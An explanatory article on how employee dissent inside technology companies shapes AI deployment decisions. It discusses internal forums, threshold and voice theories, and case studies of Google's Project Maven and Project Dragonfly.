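# Employee dissent inside technology companies and its effect on AI deployment decisions

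## How staff objections can reach a deployment decision

Employee dissent means staff objecting to something their company does or plans to do. At technology companies since 2018, much of it has concerned artificial intelligence, such as whether to sell a model to an army or release a product that some of its builders think is unsafe. Executives decide what the company deploys, meaning what it releases to the public or provides to a customer, and they can overrule staff who disagree. But executives have sometimes changed course after staff objected. The best-known case is Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that Google chose not to renew in 2018, though people still disagree about how much the objections influenced that decision.

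Most disagreement at work is private, such as when an employee raises an objection with her manager. Open dissent is objection that colleagues can see. It usually happens in an internal forum, which is any channel where many employees can read and answer one another, such as a message board, mailing list, chat channel or company meeting.

### From a post to a petition

Suppose an engineer at Google reads in a planning document that the company will launch an AI health assistant in six weeks. She has seen tests in which the assistant got drug doses wrong, and she thinks six weeks is too soon. (The case is invented, but the channels are real.)

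An employee who objects to a deployment might begin with a mailing list, where she can set out her argument at length to every subscriber. Those who reply will probably know the subject. But a mailing list doesn't count support, so forty silent readers who agree with her look the same as forty who don't. Slack, a workplace chat program common at other companies, makes support a little easier to see because colleagues can react to a message with an emoji and the program counts the reactions. Staff can also open a private Slack channel to plan their next step.

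The employee then jokes about her objection on Memegen, Google's internal board for captioned pictures. Two Google engineers, Colin McMillen and Jonathan Feinberg, created the board in October 2010, according to *Google to Tone Down Message Board After Employees Feud Over War in Gaza*, a 2024 New York Times story published by WRAL. An employee picks or uploads an image, types a caption and posts it under her work user name. Colleagues can reply and vote. For most of the board's history they could vote posts up or down, so popular posts rose to the top and unpopular ones soon dropped out of sight. More than 8,000 employees liked a post predicting that changes Google planned in 2024 would kill the board. Employees also come across controversies there without looking for them. In *Meme Dialects*, former Google employee jefftk (2022) recalled that the list of most upvoted memes was one of the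 best overviews of news inside the company.

The complaint still has to reach someone who can stop the launch. Google's company-wide meeting with executives, called TGIF, ran weekly for most of its history and has been monthly since 2020. Staff submit questions through a tool called Dory and vote on one another's, so executives can see which ones staff most want answered. If the question about drug doses comes near the top, the chief executive has to answer it or visibly pass over it. Staff then judge the answer in real time. Christopher Fong, a former Google manager, told the Times that while the founders were speaking, employees used to rush to Memegen to write what they were "thinking, but embarrassed or afraid to say" and vote on one another's commentary, which amounted to an informal poll.

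In the invented case, the chief executive replies that the product team is handling the matter. A dozen employees find this answer inadequate and write a petition asking for a three-month delay. Unlike a popular meme, a petition states a specific demand and names the people who support it. Signing is also riskier than voting for a meme, because management can read the list and signatories can't later deny that they supported the demand. Two thousand people sign, someone sends the text to a reporter, and the launch date becomes a news story.

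### Four routes to a decision

Staff objections do not by themselves oblige a company to do anything. To affect a launch, they have to change what executives know or stand to lose. Employees can do this by giving executives information, making resignations more likely, showing scattered objectors how many they are, or leaking information and bringing in outsiders. The last two mostly work by strengthening the first two.

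The simplest way is to give executives information they lack. They may never have heard about the drug doses, because a manager between them and the engineer left the test results out of a summary. A well-placed question then prevents a mistake. This works best when the objection contains a fact, and much less well when staff object to a customer on moral grounds. The executives already know who the customer is, so they learn only how strongly their staff feel, which matters to them mainly as a sign of trouble ahead.

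Companies have most reason to fear that staff who object will leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that a person who dislikes what an organisation is doing can withdraw from it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). His definition of voice, as reproduced in *Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025), covers individual and collective petitions to management, appeals to a higher authority, and protests meant to mobilise public opinion. Hirschman had customers in mind, and later scholars extended the idea to employees, as *Toward an Integration of Research on Employee Voice* (Wilkinson, Barry and Morrison, 2020) recounts. *Towards an integration of employee voice and silence* (Nechanska, Hughes and Dundon, 2018) also draws on Hirschman's scheme to describe how an employee with no voice may leave, or may stay out of loyalty and suffer in silence.

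Objections carry more weight when the staff who raise them might leave. Leverage is the harm that staff can credibly threaten to do to a company by leaving, refusing work or damaging its reputation. Suppose that forty people work on the health assistant and that the dispute raises each one's chance of quitting this year from 5 to 15 per cent. The company should then expect to lose four more people than it otherwise would. If it can replace them in a month, the loss is a nuisance. If they are the only people who understand how the system was trained, the company may have to delay the launch. A letter from four engineers who are hard to replace can therefore have more influence than a petition signed by thousands of staff in other departments.

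Executives still have to guess how many objectors would actually leave, and a long list of signatures may mislead them. Nieberle and Fladerer reviewed 163 articles on what happens after employees speak up, and they report a consistent pattern in which those who speak up are less inclined to leave. Speaking up may relieve the wish to leave, or the people who object may be the ones who mean to stay. In either case, a petition is partly a sign of attachment to the company, and managers who understand this can discount the threat of resignations.

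### Why visible numbers matter

Many employees might object if others did too. The sociologist Mark Granovetter built the standard model of this situation in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the person begins to see more benefits than drawbacks in joining.

His example is a crowd of a hundred people in a square where a riot might start. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two people have now acted, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all hundred have joined.

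If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the person with threshold 0 still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be second. Participation falls from a hundred people to one, although the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

The general rule is short. Let *r*(*t*) be the proportion of people who have acted by step *t*, and let *F*(*x*) be the proportion whose thresholds are *x* or lower. Then

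*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)],

and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*, because at that point everyone whom the current number would persuade has already joined. In the altered crowd this happens at once. One per cent have acted, and only that same one per cent have a threshold of one per cent or lower.

Granovetter meant his threshold model to cover strikes as well as riots. Being one of only a few strikers is risky, and he expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it. An engineer whose visa depends on her job is in much the same position when asked to sign a petition. Granovetter also warned against inferring what individuals think from what the group does. A petition may stall at six names because employees are content, or because hundreds would have signed only if it already had twenty names.

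Employees can respond only to the number of objectors they can see. If a hundred engineers each complain privately to a manager, each sees a count of zero, and only someone willing to act alone goes further. Vote totals on Memegen, the order of questions on Dory and the signatures on a petition all show colleagues how much agreement there is. The signals that take the least effort and risk may matter most. Someone who would never be the second name on a petition might sign it after seeing 3,000 upvotes on a meme with the same complaint, though this goes a little beyond Granovetter's model, which treats one action at a time. By the same reasoning, a company can weaken a protest by hiding the totals, without forbidding anyone to speak.

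Real workplaces are probably less sensitive to a single gap in thresholds than the example suggests. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in how individuals behave can make the model's outcome less sensitive to such gaps. In the altered crowd, if any one of the bystanders joins on impulse, the count reaches two, both people with threshold 2 join, and the others follow until all hundred have joined.

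Research on ordinary workplaces cited by Nieberle and Fladerer also suggests that employees who see a colleague speak up become more likely to do so themselves. In *If they can do it, so can I*, Snoep-Delleman and colleagues (2025) found that workers who had watched a supervisor suppress a colleague's objection thought that supervisor less responsive. These findings suggest that employees learn from how a company treats the first person to object.

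### When the argument leaves the building

A leak to the press lets customers, legislators and regulators, who don't read internal forums such as Google's Memegen, add their own pressure. Reporters can also compare the company's public claims with what its staff say in private. In May 2026, as Google opened its annual developer conference with a programme full of AI products, an employee posted a meme in which the company was announcing "entirely new ways to slop". A copy reached a reporter, and 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* (2026) contrasted it with the chief executive's statement that AI generates 75 per cent of the company's new code.

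Employees who leak material risk being identified. A 404 Media reporter explained in *Behind the Blog* that he had redrawn memes from scratch instead of publishing the images he received, in case management could use the originals to trace his sources.

Leaks can also harm the leaker's colleagues. In August 2017, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was due to hold a company-wide meeting about a memo on diversity by James Damore, an engineer he had just fired. Somebody leaked the questions staff had submitted on Dory, and some websites began naming the employees who had asked them. *Google CEO Cancels Town Hall on Anti-Diversity Memo* (Abrams, 2017) reported that Pichai cancelled the meeting shortly before it was due to start. He told staff that people were afraid of being "outed" for asking a question. The leak brought outside attention but also shut the forum that same afternoon. Executives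 would again cite the harm from leaks when they limited internal debate in later years.

### What research on employee voice finds

Many academic studies examine when managers act on what staff tell them, but they fit these disputes imperfectly. Elizabeth Morrison, a management scholar, has reviewed this literature at least three times, in 2011, 2014 and 2023. The 2023 review covered 158 papers. According to The Field Guide's *Employee Voice and Silence*, an online summary of that review, she defined voice narrowly, as informal and discretionary upward communication meant to bring about improvement. This definition excludes whistleblowing to outsiders and talk among colleagues, including much of what happens on an internal forum.

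Wilkinson and colleagues, Morrison among them, describe two groups of scholars who rarely read each other's work on employee voice. Scholars of industrial relations study collective channels such as unions, assume that workers and management have conflicting interests, and treat leaving the job as the alternative to voice. Scholars of organisational behaviour study individuals speaking to a supervisor, assume that interests mostly align, and treat silence as the alternative. Most of the evidence on how managers respond comes from the second group. A petition by well-paid engineers against a military contract fits neither approach, because it is collective but usually not about pay or conditions, and it often has no union behind it.

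With that caution, the findings are fairly clear. Nieberle and Fladerer report that managers are more likely to back a suggestion for improvement than a warning about harm. They favour high-quality ideas, and important ideas that take little effort to carry out. Phrasing the point as a question and being explicit about the problem both help. Managers give less support to objections they find rude or threatening, and they feel more threatened when an employee raises a matter in public or goes over their heads.

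A petition to stop a launch goes against nearly everything on that list, because it is a public warning, addressed to the top of the company, and expensive to grant. If these results carry over, open dissent should seldom succeed by persuasion, and when it does succeed, the reason is more likely to be the consequences of refusing. The results may not carry over completely. Nieberle and Fladerer left out studies of teams speaking up together, and they warn that many of the studies measured everything at a single moment, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect. Nobody in this literature has run an experiment on how a chief executive responds to a petition with 3,000 signatures.

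The penalty for objecting is less certain. In an experiment that the Institute for Public Relations summarises, teams chose a supply strategy for a small bookshop chain's new music department. Members who challenged the existing approach tended to get less support for their ideas and lower performance ratings. But across the wider literature, Nieberle and Fladerer found that managers mostly give higher ratings to people who speak up. The results may differ because managers respond better to suggested improvements than to criticism of a plan.

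*Why Managers Do Not Seek Voice from Employees* argues that managers ask for opinions more when they believe they have the power to change things, and more still when they also take a long-term view. A middle manager at a large company can't cancel a product that the chief executive has already announced, which may help explain why staff take their questions directly to top executives. The employee's status also matters. Morrison's 2023 review includes evidence that supervisors give high-status employees more credit for speaking up, even when lower-status employees do it more often. A few senior researchers may therefore get a hearing when a much larger group of junior employees does not.

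Morrison's review also cites a meta-analysis and a six-month panel study which found that silence is more than the absence of voice, as researchers had tended to treat it. Speaking up depends most on whether people think it will have an impact, while keeping quiet depends most on whether they feel safe. Employees could therefore stop raising objections at a company that never punishes anyone for them, just because it never acts on what they say. Morrison also identified ethical objection as the largest gap in the field. The standard questionnaires don't cover reporting misconduct, so the literature is least informative about the kind of speech that matters most in disputes over AI.

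### How to judge a case

General findings can't show what happened in a particular dispute, and "the protest worked" can mean several things. The possible outcomes fall into five categories, based on what the company did about the decision staff contested.

| Result | What the company did |
|---|---|
| Cancelled | Gave up the product or contract, or declined to renew it |
| Delayed | Went ahead, but later than planned |
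| Altered | Went ahead with a change to the product, its terms or its permitted uses |
| New policy only | Left the contested decision standing and adopted a rule or review process for future ones |
| No change | Went ahead as planned |

Interpreting the result of a staff objection requires knowing what staff demanded, what changed, what else was pressing on the decision, and whether the result lasted. A three-month delay fully satisfies people who asked for one but gives very little to people who wanted the product scrapped. Because a company's actions can differ from its announcements, evidence of change has to come from the product or the contract itself. Even a real change may not last if the company does much the same thing two years later under another name.

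The question about other pressures is usually the hardest to answer. In the health assistant example, the company might postpone the launch ten days after the petition, in the same fortnight that a regulator sends a letter and a rival's product gives someone dangerous advice. Either event could explain the delay. The bad test results on drug doses that led the engineer to object could also explain it. They would have worried the executives too, who might have postponed the launch even if she had said nothing. The protest and the delay would then have the same cause, and neither would have caused the other. Staff may also be more likely to protest against projects that already look shaky, which would make protest seem more effective than it is.

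The company's own explanation doesn't reveal much about whether staff objections changed a decision either. Executives sometimes have a reason to deny that a petition influenced them, since admitting it would encourage another, and sometimes have a reason to credit it so that they look responsive. Documents written before the decision are better evidence, as is a comparison with a rival that faced the same outside pressure but no staff revolt. If the rival went ahead, the objections are more likely to have mattered. Staff influence can also be underestimated, because objections that fail to delay one launch may still make executives unwilling to propose another.

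The public record also leaves out most objections that succeed early, because there is usually nothing to report. An engineer raises a concern about drug doses at a design meeting, someone moves the date, and no petition forms. For *The Voice Cultivation Process*, Satterstrom, Kerrissey and DiBenigno followed one healthcare team for 31 months. Team members put 208 ideas to people with more authority, who turned most of them down on the spot. Yet 49 of the ideas were implemented after an apparent rejection, because colleagues continued to support them and raised them again later. An observer who had seen only the first meetings would have counted those 49 as failures. Objections that are quietly defeated or never voiced also go unrecorded. The disputes that do become public are mostly those in which management had already said no at least once, so they are a poor guide to how often staff get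 their way.

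## Project Maven, 2018: a petition and a contract that was not renewed

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to get machine learning into military use quickly, starting with drone video. American drones recorded far more footage than analysts could watch. Conger and Cameron made Google's involvement public in March 2018 in the Gizmodo story *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. They reported that Maven's software would pick out vehicles and other objects in as many as 38 categories, and that it could help the military track individuals as they came and went.

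Google had joined the project in September 2017 on an 18-month contract. The contract ran through ECS Federal, a technology staffing company in Virginia, and this arrangement obscured Google's role from the public, according to *Google is quietly providing AI technology for drone strike targeting project* (Fang, 2018). Google did not announce its role, though its executives had argued about whether to reveal it. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) includes their emails. Aileen Black, who worked in defence sales, predicted that the news "will eventually get out" and suggested releasing it on Google's own terms. Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, thought the subject was "red meat to the media" and wanted to protect the company's image as a maker of humane AI.

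### From an internal post to a petition

The first objections came from people close to the work. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019), a Fortune feature that drew on interviews with 32 current and former employees, reports that several senior engineers took their concerns to management before most of the company had heard of Maven. Early in 2018, nine engineers in the cloud division also refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that keeps a customer's data on physically separate hardware and that Google needed to compete for sensitive military contracts. *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (Bloomberg, 2018) gives conflicting accounts of the result. One source said that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, had postponed the feature, and another said that the engineers had got it scaled down. Colleagues called the engineers the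 Group of Nine, and the employees who spoke to Bloomberg saw their refusal as a catalyst for the larger protests.

Most staff outside the cloud division learned of Maven in February 2018, five months after Google signed the contract. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, drew attention to it in an internal blog post, according to co-workers' accounts in the New York Times Magazine, excerpted by the AI Now Institute. The news spread on a mailing list around the end of the month. Fong-Jones opposed leaking product information because, she told Kowitt, leaks give management a strong justification for telling staff less. Somebody told reporters anyway, and Gizmodo and The Intercept both published stories on 6 March. A Google spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company was supplying open-source software to help recognise objects in unclassified data, and that the software flagged images for human review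 and was "for non-offensive uses only".

Executives defended the contract at that month's TGIF meetings. At one, an employee said she had left a job at the Defense Department to avoid contributing to military technology, and she asked how she could tell management that Maven was not acceptable. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, told her that being able to ask the question there already gave her a powerful voice. The company also held three town halls on the ethics of AI.

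A group of employees had meanwhile written to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They opened their letter by stating that Google "should not be in the business of war." They demanded that the company cancel Project Maven and "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The Software Ethics Casebook reproduces both demands.

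The letter had more than 3,100 signatures, including dozens from senior engineers, when Shane and Wakabayashi's *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (2018) reported it on 4 April. A company spokesman replied that most people had signed before Google could explain the project, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. But the count had passed 4,000 by the start of June, so at least several hundred people signed after they had heard, or could have heard, the explanation. Kowitt puts the eventual total at nearly 5,000.

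The organisers kept the issue in front of executives between these milestones. They made sure somebody asked about Maven at TGIF every week, kept a tally of colleagues who quit over it, handed out stickers and made mocking memes. A few employees went on "interview strikes", declining to help interview and recruit job candidates.

In mid-May Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning, for reasons that ranged from the ethics of the work to management's lack of openness (Gray 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*). Bloomberg estimated that 4,000 signatures represented roughly 5 per cent of full-time staff, which implies a workforce of about 80,000. A dozen departures do no direct harm to a company that size, but some of those who left were close to the project. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland who quit over Maven, told Kowitt that her work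 would have enabled its later stages.

Executives made the dispute worse by giving staff a wrong figure for the contract's value. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had told a company meeting that it was worth only $9 million, but Black's email put Google's share at $15 million. Greene admitted in an internal note on 8 June that she "did not always have accurate information". She wrote that she had held back the correction because she expected it to leak and set off more press coverage.

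### The case for doing the work

Defence officials argued that the military could not build such systems without the technology industry. Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine officer who led Maven, told a technology conference in 2017 that the United States was in an AI arms race and could build a working system only "with commercial partners alongside us". The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, had compared the importance of winning the AI race to that of nuclear weapons in the 1940s, according to The Intercept. On that view, a leading AI company that refuses to help leaves its own country's forces worse equipped without holding back any other country's. The protest also made Google look like an unreliable supplier. Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) recalled that in April a senior defence official had described the ambivalence inside the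 company as "baggage" that made it a less attractive partner.

Greene said the work was meant to save lives. This is plausible, since analysts with better help identifying what is on the screen may make fewer fatal mistakes. But the Pentagon had asked bidders for technology to help analysts interpret footage and so better target bombing strikes against the Islamic State. Google could call its software non-offensive because a person reviewed the flagged images before anyone acted on them, but the protesters were worried about what happened after that review.

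Not all staff agreed with the petition. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, supported selling the defence industry services such as Gmail, and had reservations about using AI for autonomous weapons. Other employees were tired of the campaigning. One complained in an internal post, quoted by Fortune (2019), of "a new cycle of outrage every few days" and of constant petitions for or against Google's latest project. Executives regularly described the activists as a small, vocal group, and about 95 per cent of the staff did not sign. Granovetter warned against inferring opinions from behaviour, and we can't tell from that figure how many people liked the contract and how many were indifferent or afraid. With so few signatures, though, the organisers couldn't show that they spoke for a majority.

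### What Google granted

Greene announced the decision on Friday 1 June, at the cloud division's weekly staff meeting. Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reports that she said the contract would run out in March 2019 and "there will be no follow-on to Maven". That afternoon the organisers sent the signatories a celebratory email.

Google refused the petition's request to cancel the contract. In a public post on 7 June, *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) acknowledged the calls to cancel and answered that Google Cloud "honors its contracts". The company therefore kept working on Maven for another nine months. The case still counts as cancelled on the outcome scale because Google gave up a renewal that its sales staff had expected to be much larger than the original deal.

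Google partly met the second demand. In its AI Principles, published the same day, it promised not to design or deploy weapons, or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury. It also ruled out surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. But it said it would keep working with armed forces in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The petitioners had wanted a ban on "warfare technology", a much broader category than weapons.

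The new rules might not have excluded Maven. On one reading, the principal purpose of software that labels objects in video for an analyst is intelligence work, and the injury comes several steps later. Greene evidently thought the contract was compatible with the principles, since she promised to complete it in a way consistent with them. If she was right, Google dropped Maven by a separate decision, and the rules left it room to take on similar work.

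Staff and management also disagreed about what Google had promised. The organisers' email told signatories that Google would "not pursue similar DoD contracts", but people with knowledge of the decision told The Intercept that the company had made no commitment to forgo other military contracts involving AI. The organisers urged colleagues to make sure that staff were not "cut out of the process" of governing the principles, but the published text gave employees no formal role in it. Google removed the central promise, its weapons pledge, from its website in February 2025, as the journalist Beatrice Nolan (2026) noted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

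### The decision not to bid for JEDI

Four months after the Maven announcement, Google gave up a chance at the far larger Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years, to move Defense Department data and computing to a commercial cloud. In her 2017 emails, Black had called Maven "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to the cloud. Because of Maven, the Pentagon was also speeding up Google's security certification, which she called "priceless".

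On 8 October 2018 Google said it would not bid on JEDI, the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract. It "couldn't be assured" that the work would align with its AI Principles, and parts of the contract fell outside its existing government certifications, according to Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*. A spokesman said Google would have competed for portions of the contract if the Pentagon had been willing to use several suppliers, Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract* reported.

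Google's lack of certifications might have been enough on its own. Google had clearance to handle government data at the "moderate" level, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearance, according to Firstpost. Bloomberg considered Google a long shot even before the protests, because it had less experience with the older systems that large agencies run. Staff may have contributed a little to this weakness, since the Group of Nine refused to build the air gap, a feature that national security customers wanted. But the feature wasn't technically very difficult, and Google could have given the job to other engineers.

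So Google probably withdrew a JEDI bid it expected to lose, and citing its principles required no sacrifice. Black said that same week that Google was "heavily pursuing" Pentagon contracts open to several cloud suppliers, according to Edwards (2018). The Next Web reported that Google later won a share of one such contract, worth $9 billion. JEDI is therefore much weaker evidence of staff influence than Maven, though accounts of the period often fail to distinguish the two.

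### How much of the decision staff pressure explains

Google's executives had badly wanted the Maven contract. Black described a five-month race among "AI heavyweights" that included Amazon. She valued the initial deal at $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would receive $15 million over 18 months, and wrote that spending was "budgeted at 250 M per year" as the programme grew. The Intercept took this to be Google's expected revenue, but it could also refer to the whole programme. In that case, Google would have received $125 million to $150 million a year if its share had stayed at 50 to 60 per cent. Either figure is at least ten times the $10 million a year Google was earning from the first contract.

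Nobody has reported that the software failed or that the Pentagon was dissatisfied. The change between September 2017 and June 2018 was that staff, and then the public, found out about the project. Greene reportedly gave this as the reason for not renewing the contract. According to three people who spoke to Gizmodo, she told the meeting that the backlash "has been terrible for the company", that Google would turn Maven down if it were deciding now, and that it had taken the contract when it was pursuing military work harder. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) includes the remarks. They are second-hand, but she was speaking to her own division and had little reason to flatter the protesters.

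"Backlash" covers bad press as well as unhappy staff, and bad press is the obvious other explanation for the decision. Li was worrying about headlines months before the petition, and the announcement came one day after The Intercept published the executives' emails. The leak probably didn't cause the decision, because Google had already told the New York Times that week that its forthcoming principles would preclude the use of AI in weaponry. But the leak may have hurried the announcement.

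But much of the bad press is better understood as one way staff put pressure on Google than as a separate source of pressure. Employees described the internal argument to Gizmodo, the letter to Pichai leaked to the New York Times, and people who were quitting explained their reasons to reporters. Without them, journalists would eventually have had a story about an obscure subcontract, perhaps through a freedom of information request, as Black expected, but they would not have had three months of stories about a company at odds with its own engineers.

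More than 700 outside academics signed a letter asking Google to end the contract and to commit never to develop military technologies, which Peter Asaro of The New School organised in support of the employees' petition. The academics also criticised Amazon and Microsoft, which they said had similar contracts. Amazon had some computing work related to Maven, according to the Google emails, yet Kowitt describes it as open and unapologetic about its military business. The comparison with Google is rough, since Amazon had never told its staff "Don't be evil" and got less press attention over Maven, but it suggests that criticism from academics was not enough to make a company leave.

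The Maven contract was worth $15 million over 18 months, less than $200 for each Google employee, so the company could drop it without any visible effect on its results. The contract's small size doesn't explain why Google wanted to give in to its employees, given the growth that its sales team expected.

Google's leaders gave a different account. Greene wrote that the company had seen the need for principles when it first considered the contract, and a spokesperson told Gizmodo in March that Google was developing policies on military uses of machine learning. A policy might therefore have appeared without the petition, although Google had worked under the contract for about six months without publishing one. Pichai told a conference later in 2018 that "We don't run the company by referendum", and said he had listened to the people who were actually building AI. But those people were employees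 too, and some of them objected. If he meant what he said, a few hard-to-replace specialists counted for more than the thousands who signed the petition, which fits Hirschman's idea of exit.

Staff pressure, amplified by press coverage, was probably the decisive reason the contract was not renewed. It is much harder to say whether the same campaign would have worked against a contract already bringing in $250 million a year.

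### Maven without Google

A month after the news of Google's role broke, the Pentagon allocated another $100 million to Maven. In early 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff by email that another technology company would take over Google's work on Maven's image recognition. That company would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud computing service, without Google's AI tools. Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement, according to The Intercept.

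By December 2019 Palantir, a data analysis company that already supplied US immigration agencies, was reportedly working on Maven (The Next Web, 2019). In 2024 it won a five-year contract to extend the Maven Smart System to thousands of users in five of the military's combatant commands (Albon, 2024). By March 2026 the system was the US military's primary AI operating system, according to Free Malaysia Today (2026). In a memo that month, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make it a programme of record, a status that brings stable funding (DefenseScoop, 2026).

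The number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, after the United States went to war with Iran. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Maven now combines many sources of intelligence for commanders, which makes it much bigger than the 2017 project Google worked on, which labelled objects in drone video. Still, staff who feared in 2018 that the first contract was a step towards large-scale AI-assisted targeting were right about the programme's direction.

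The protest ended Google's involvement in Project Maven but did not stop the technology. A supplier's withdrawal holds a project back only if the supplier is hard to replace, and more than 100 companies had attended an industry event about Maven in October 2017. The handover may have delayed the Pentagon somewhat, but later events show little sign of it.

How much this counts against the protesters depends on what they wanted. Many didn't want to take part in killing, even if others did. Meredith Whittaker, an AI researcher at Google who helped lead the resistance, summed up the feeling among technology workers as "I don't want to be complicit in this". The non-renewal met that aim for as long as Google kept to it, but it achieved very little for anyone who wanted the military to use less AI in choosing targets. Maven also became harder to monitor from outside, because it was exempted from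 reporters' freedom of information requests soon after the Google dispute became national news, according to a Lawfare review of Katrina Manson's book on the project.

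## Project Dragonfly, 2018 to 2019: a secret product and the reviewers kept out of it

In the spring of 2018, while thousands of Google employees were protesting against Maven, a few hundred of their colleagues were working on Project Dragonfly, a search engine for mainland China that would leave out whatever the Chinese government censors. Almost nobody else at the company had heard of it. Google had run a censored search service in China from 2006 until 2010, when it withdrew in protest at censorship and the hacking of activists' email accounts. Executives began discussing a return in 2016. Dragonfly never launched. Well over a thousand employees had signed letters to try to stop it, and a handful of reviewers whose job was to check the product for privacy risks had also tried to stop it.

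Most of the details come from The Intercept's *Inside Google's Effort to Develop a Censored Search Engine in China* (2018) and the outlet's later stories, which drew on leaked documents and mostly anonymous staff. Many of those staff disliked the project, and Google seldom answered the outlet's questions, so the coverage includes little of the executives' side.

### A search engine that followed Beijing's rules

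Dragonfly was a phone app that would show no results for some searches and remove websites that China blocks from the results of others. The Intercept's *Google China Prototype Links Searches to Phone Numbers* (2018) reported that the prototype tied each search to the user's phone number, and that its blacklist included the Mandarin for "human rights", "student protest" and "Nobel Prize". One source said that Google had hard-coded the app to show air pollution figures supplied from Beijing.

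Google planned to run the service with a Chinese partner because Chinese law requires internet companies to keep their servers in the country. The partner's staff would have been able to add terms to the blacklist. According to The Intercept (2018), an engineer Google had asked to work on Dragonfly wrote in an internal memo that the partner would also have "unilateral access" to people's search histories. Companies in China must give data to the security agencies on request, so the police could have found out who had searched for a banned phrase.

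Some staff wanted Google to go ahead with Dragonfly. Several hundred reportedly signed an internal memo that called the project "well aligned with Google's mission", since China has more internet users than any other country and most of them can't use Google's services. The Register's *Google internal revolt grows as search-engine Spartacuses prepare strike over China* (2018) quotes the memo. Others argued that leaving China in 2010 had done little to change Beijing's policy and had made Google irrelevant to internet users there.

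### The privacy review of 2017

Google's legal, privacy and security staff are gatekeepers who must review and formally approve every new product before it launches. In January 2017 Google gave the privacy review of Dragonfly to Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who had been at the company for 14 years. He was later the first person who had worked on the project to discuss it on the record, in The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project*.

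At an early meeting, executives disclosed that the system would depend on the partner's data centres, probably in Beijing or Shanghai. Zunger warned them that the authorities might interrogate or detain people for their searches. He and the other reviewers, six to eight people in all, wanted to check whether the system could resist hackers, whether users would control their own data, and whether the app might lead people to reveal information by accident. According to Zunger, Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's business in China, replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions".

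In a report of more than a dozen pages, the reviewers concluded that the Chinese government would expect Google to work as part of its system of policing and surveillance. In Europe or North America, Google could contest a government demand in court, refuse to build surveillance tools, or tell users how the authorities might use their data, but in China all of this would be difficult or impossible.

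Zunger planned to present these findings to Pichai and other senior leaders. Executives kept postponing the meeting, and when they held it in late June 2017, nobody told Zunger or the security team. He had already decided to take a job elsewhere, and said he could not have approved the project "in good conscience". Three colleagues who had worked on Dragonfly corroborated his account of how Beaumont treated the reviewers. Google told The Register that its engineers had consulted many privacy and security specialists, and that a launch would require a full privacy review, which the project had never reached.

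Google's reply and Zunger's complaint can both be accurate. If reviewers can only refuse approval at the end, executives can ignore them throughout development, which lasted nearly two years for Dragonfly.

Managers also compartmentalised the project, limiting knowledge of it to the staff who worked on it, as AI laboratories would later do with their own projects. Only about 300 of Google's 88,000 employees had been told about Dragonfly. Managers warned some of them that they could lose their jobs for discussing it, and told others to deflect questions from teammates. Teams within the project had to communicate through Beaumont's staff, even about technical problems. They were not to raise it with Brin, who had pushed for the withdrawal in 2010. One employee told The Intercept that the leaders' "biggest fear was that internal opposition would slow our operations".

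### The leak and the first letter

The Intercept revealed Dragonfly on 1 August 2018. Managers cut off access to documents about it, and for two weeks executives told staff nothing. Meanwhile, employees made memes, including one in which a Chinese user searched for the Tiananmen Square massacre and was told it was a myth.

By mid-August about 1,400 employees had signed an internal letter, which some of the Maven organisers had helped to write. Gizmodo's *Here's the Letter 1,400 Google Workers Sent Leadership* gives the full text. The signatories asked for:

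- an ethics review structure that included rank-and-file employees
- ombudspeople, with staff having a say in choosing them
- enough openness for employees to make an ethical choice about what they worked on
- published ethical assessments of Dragonfly, Maven and the "air gap" security feature that nine engineers had refused to build

The organisers asked Google for a permanent say in its decisions and did not ask it to cancel Dragonfly. They had learned from Maven that they could win an argument about one contract while executives were preparing the next secret project. They also noted that work on Dragonfly had continued after Google published its AI Principles, which they took to cover search, and concluded that principles alone were not enough.

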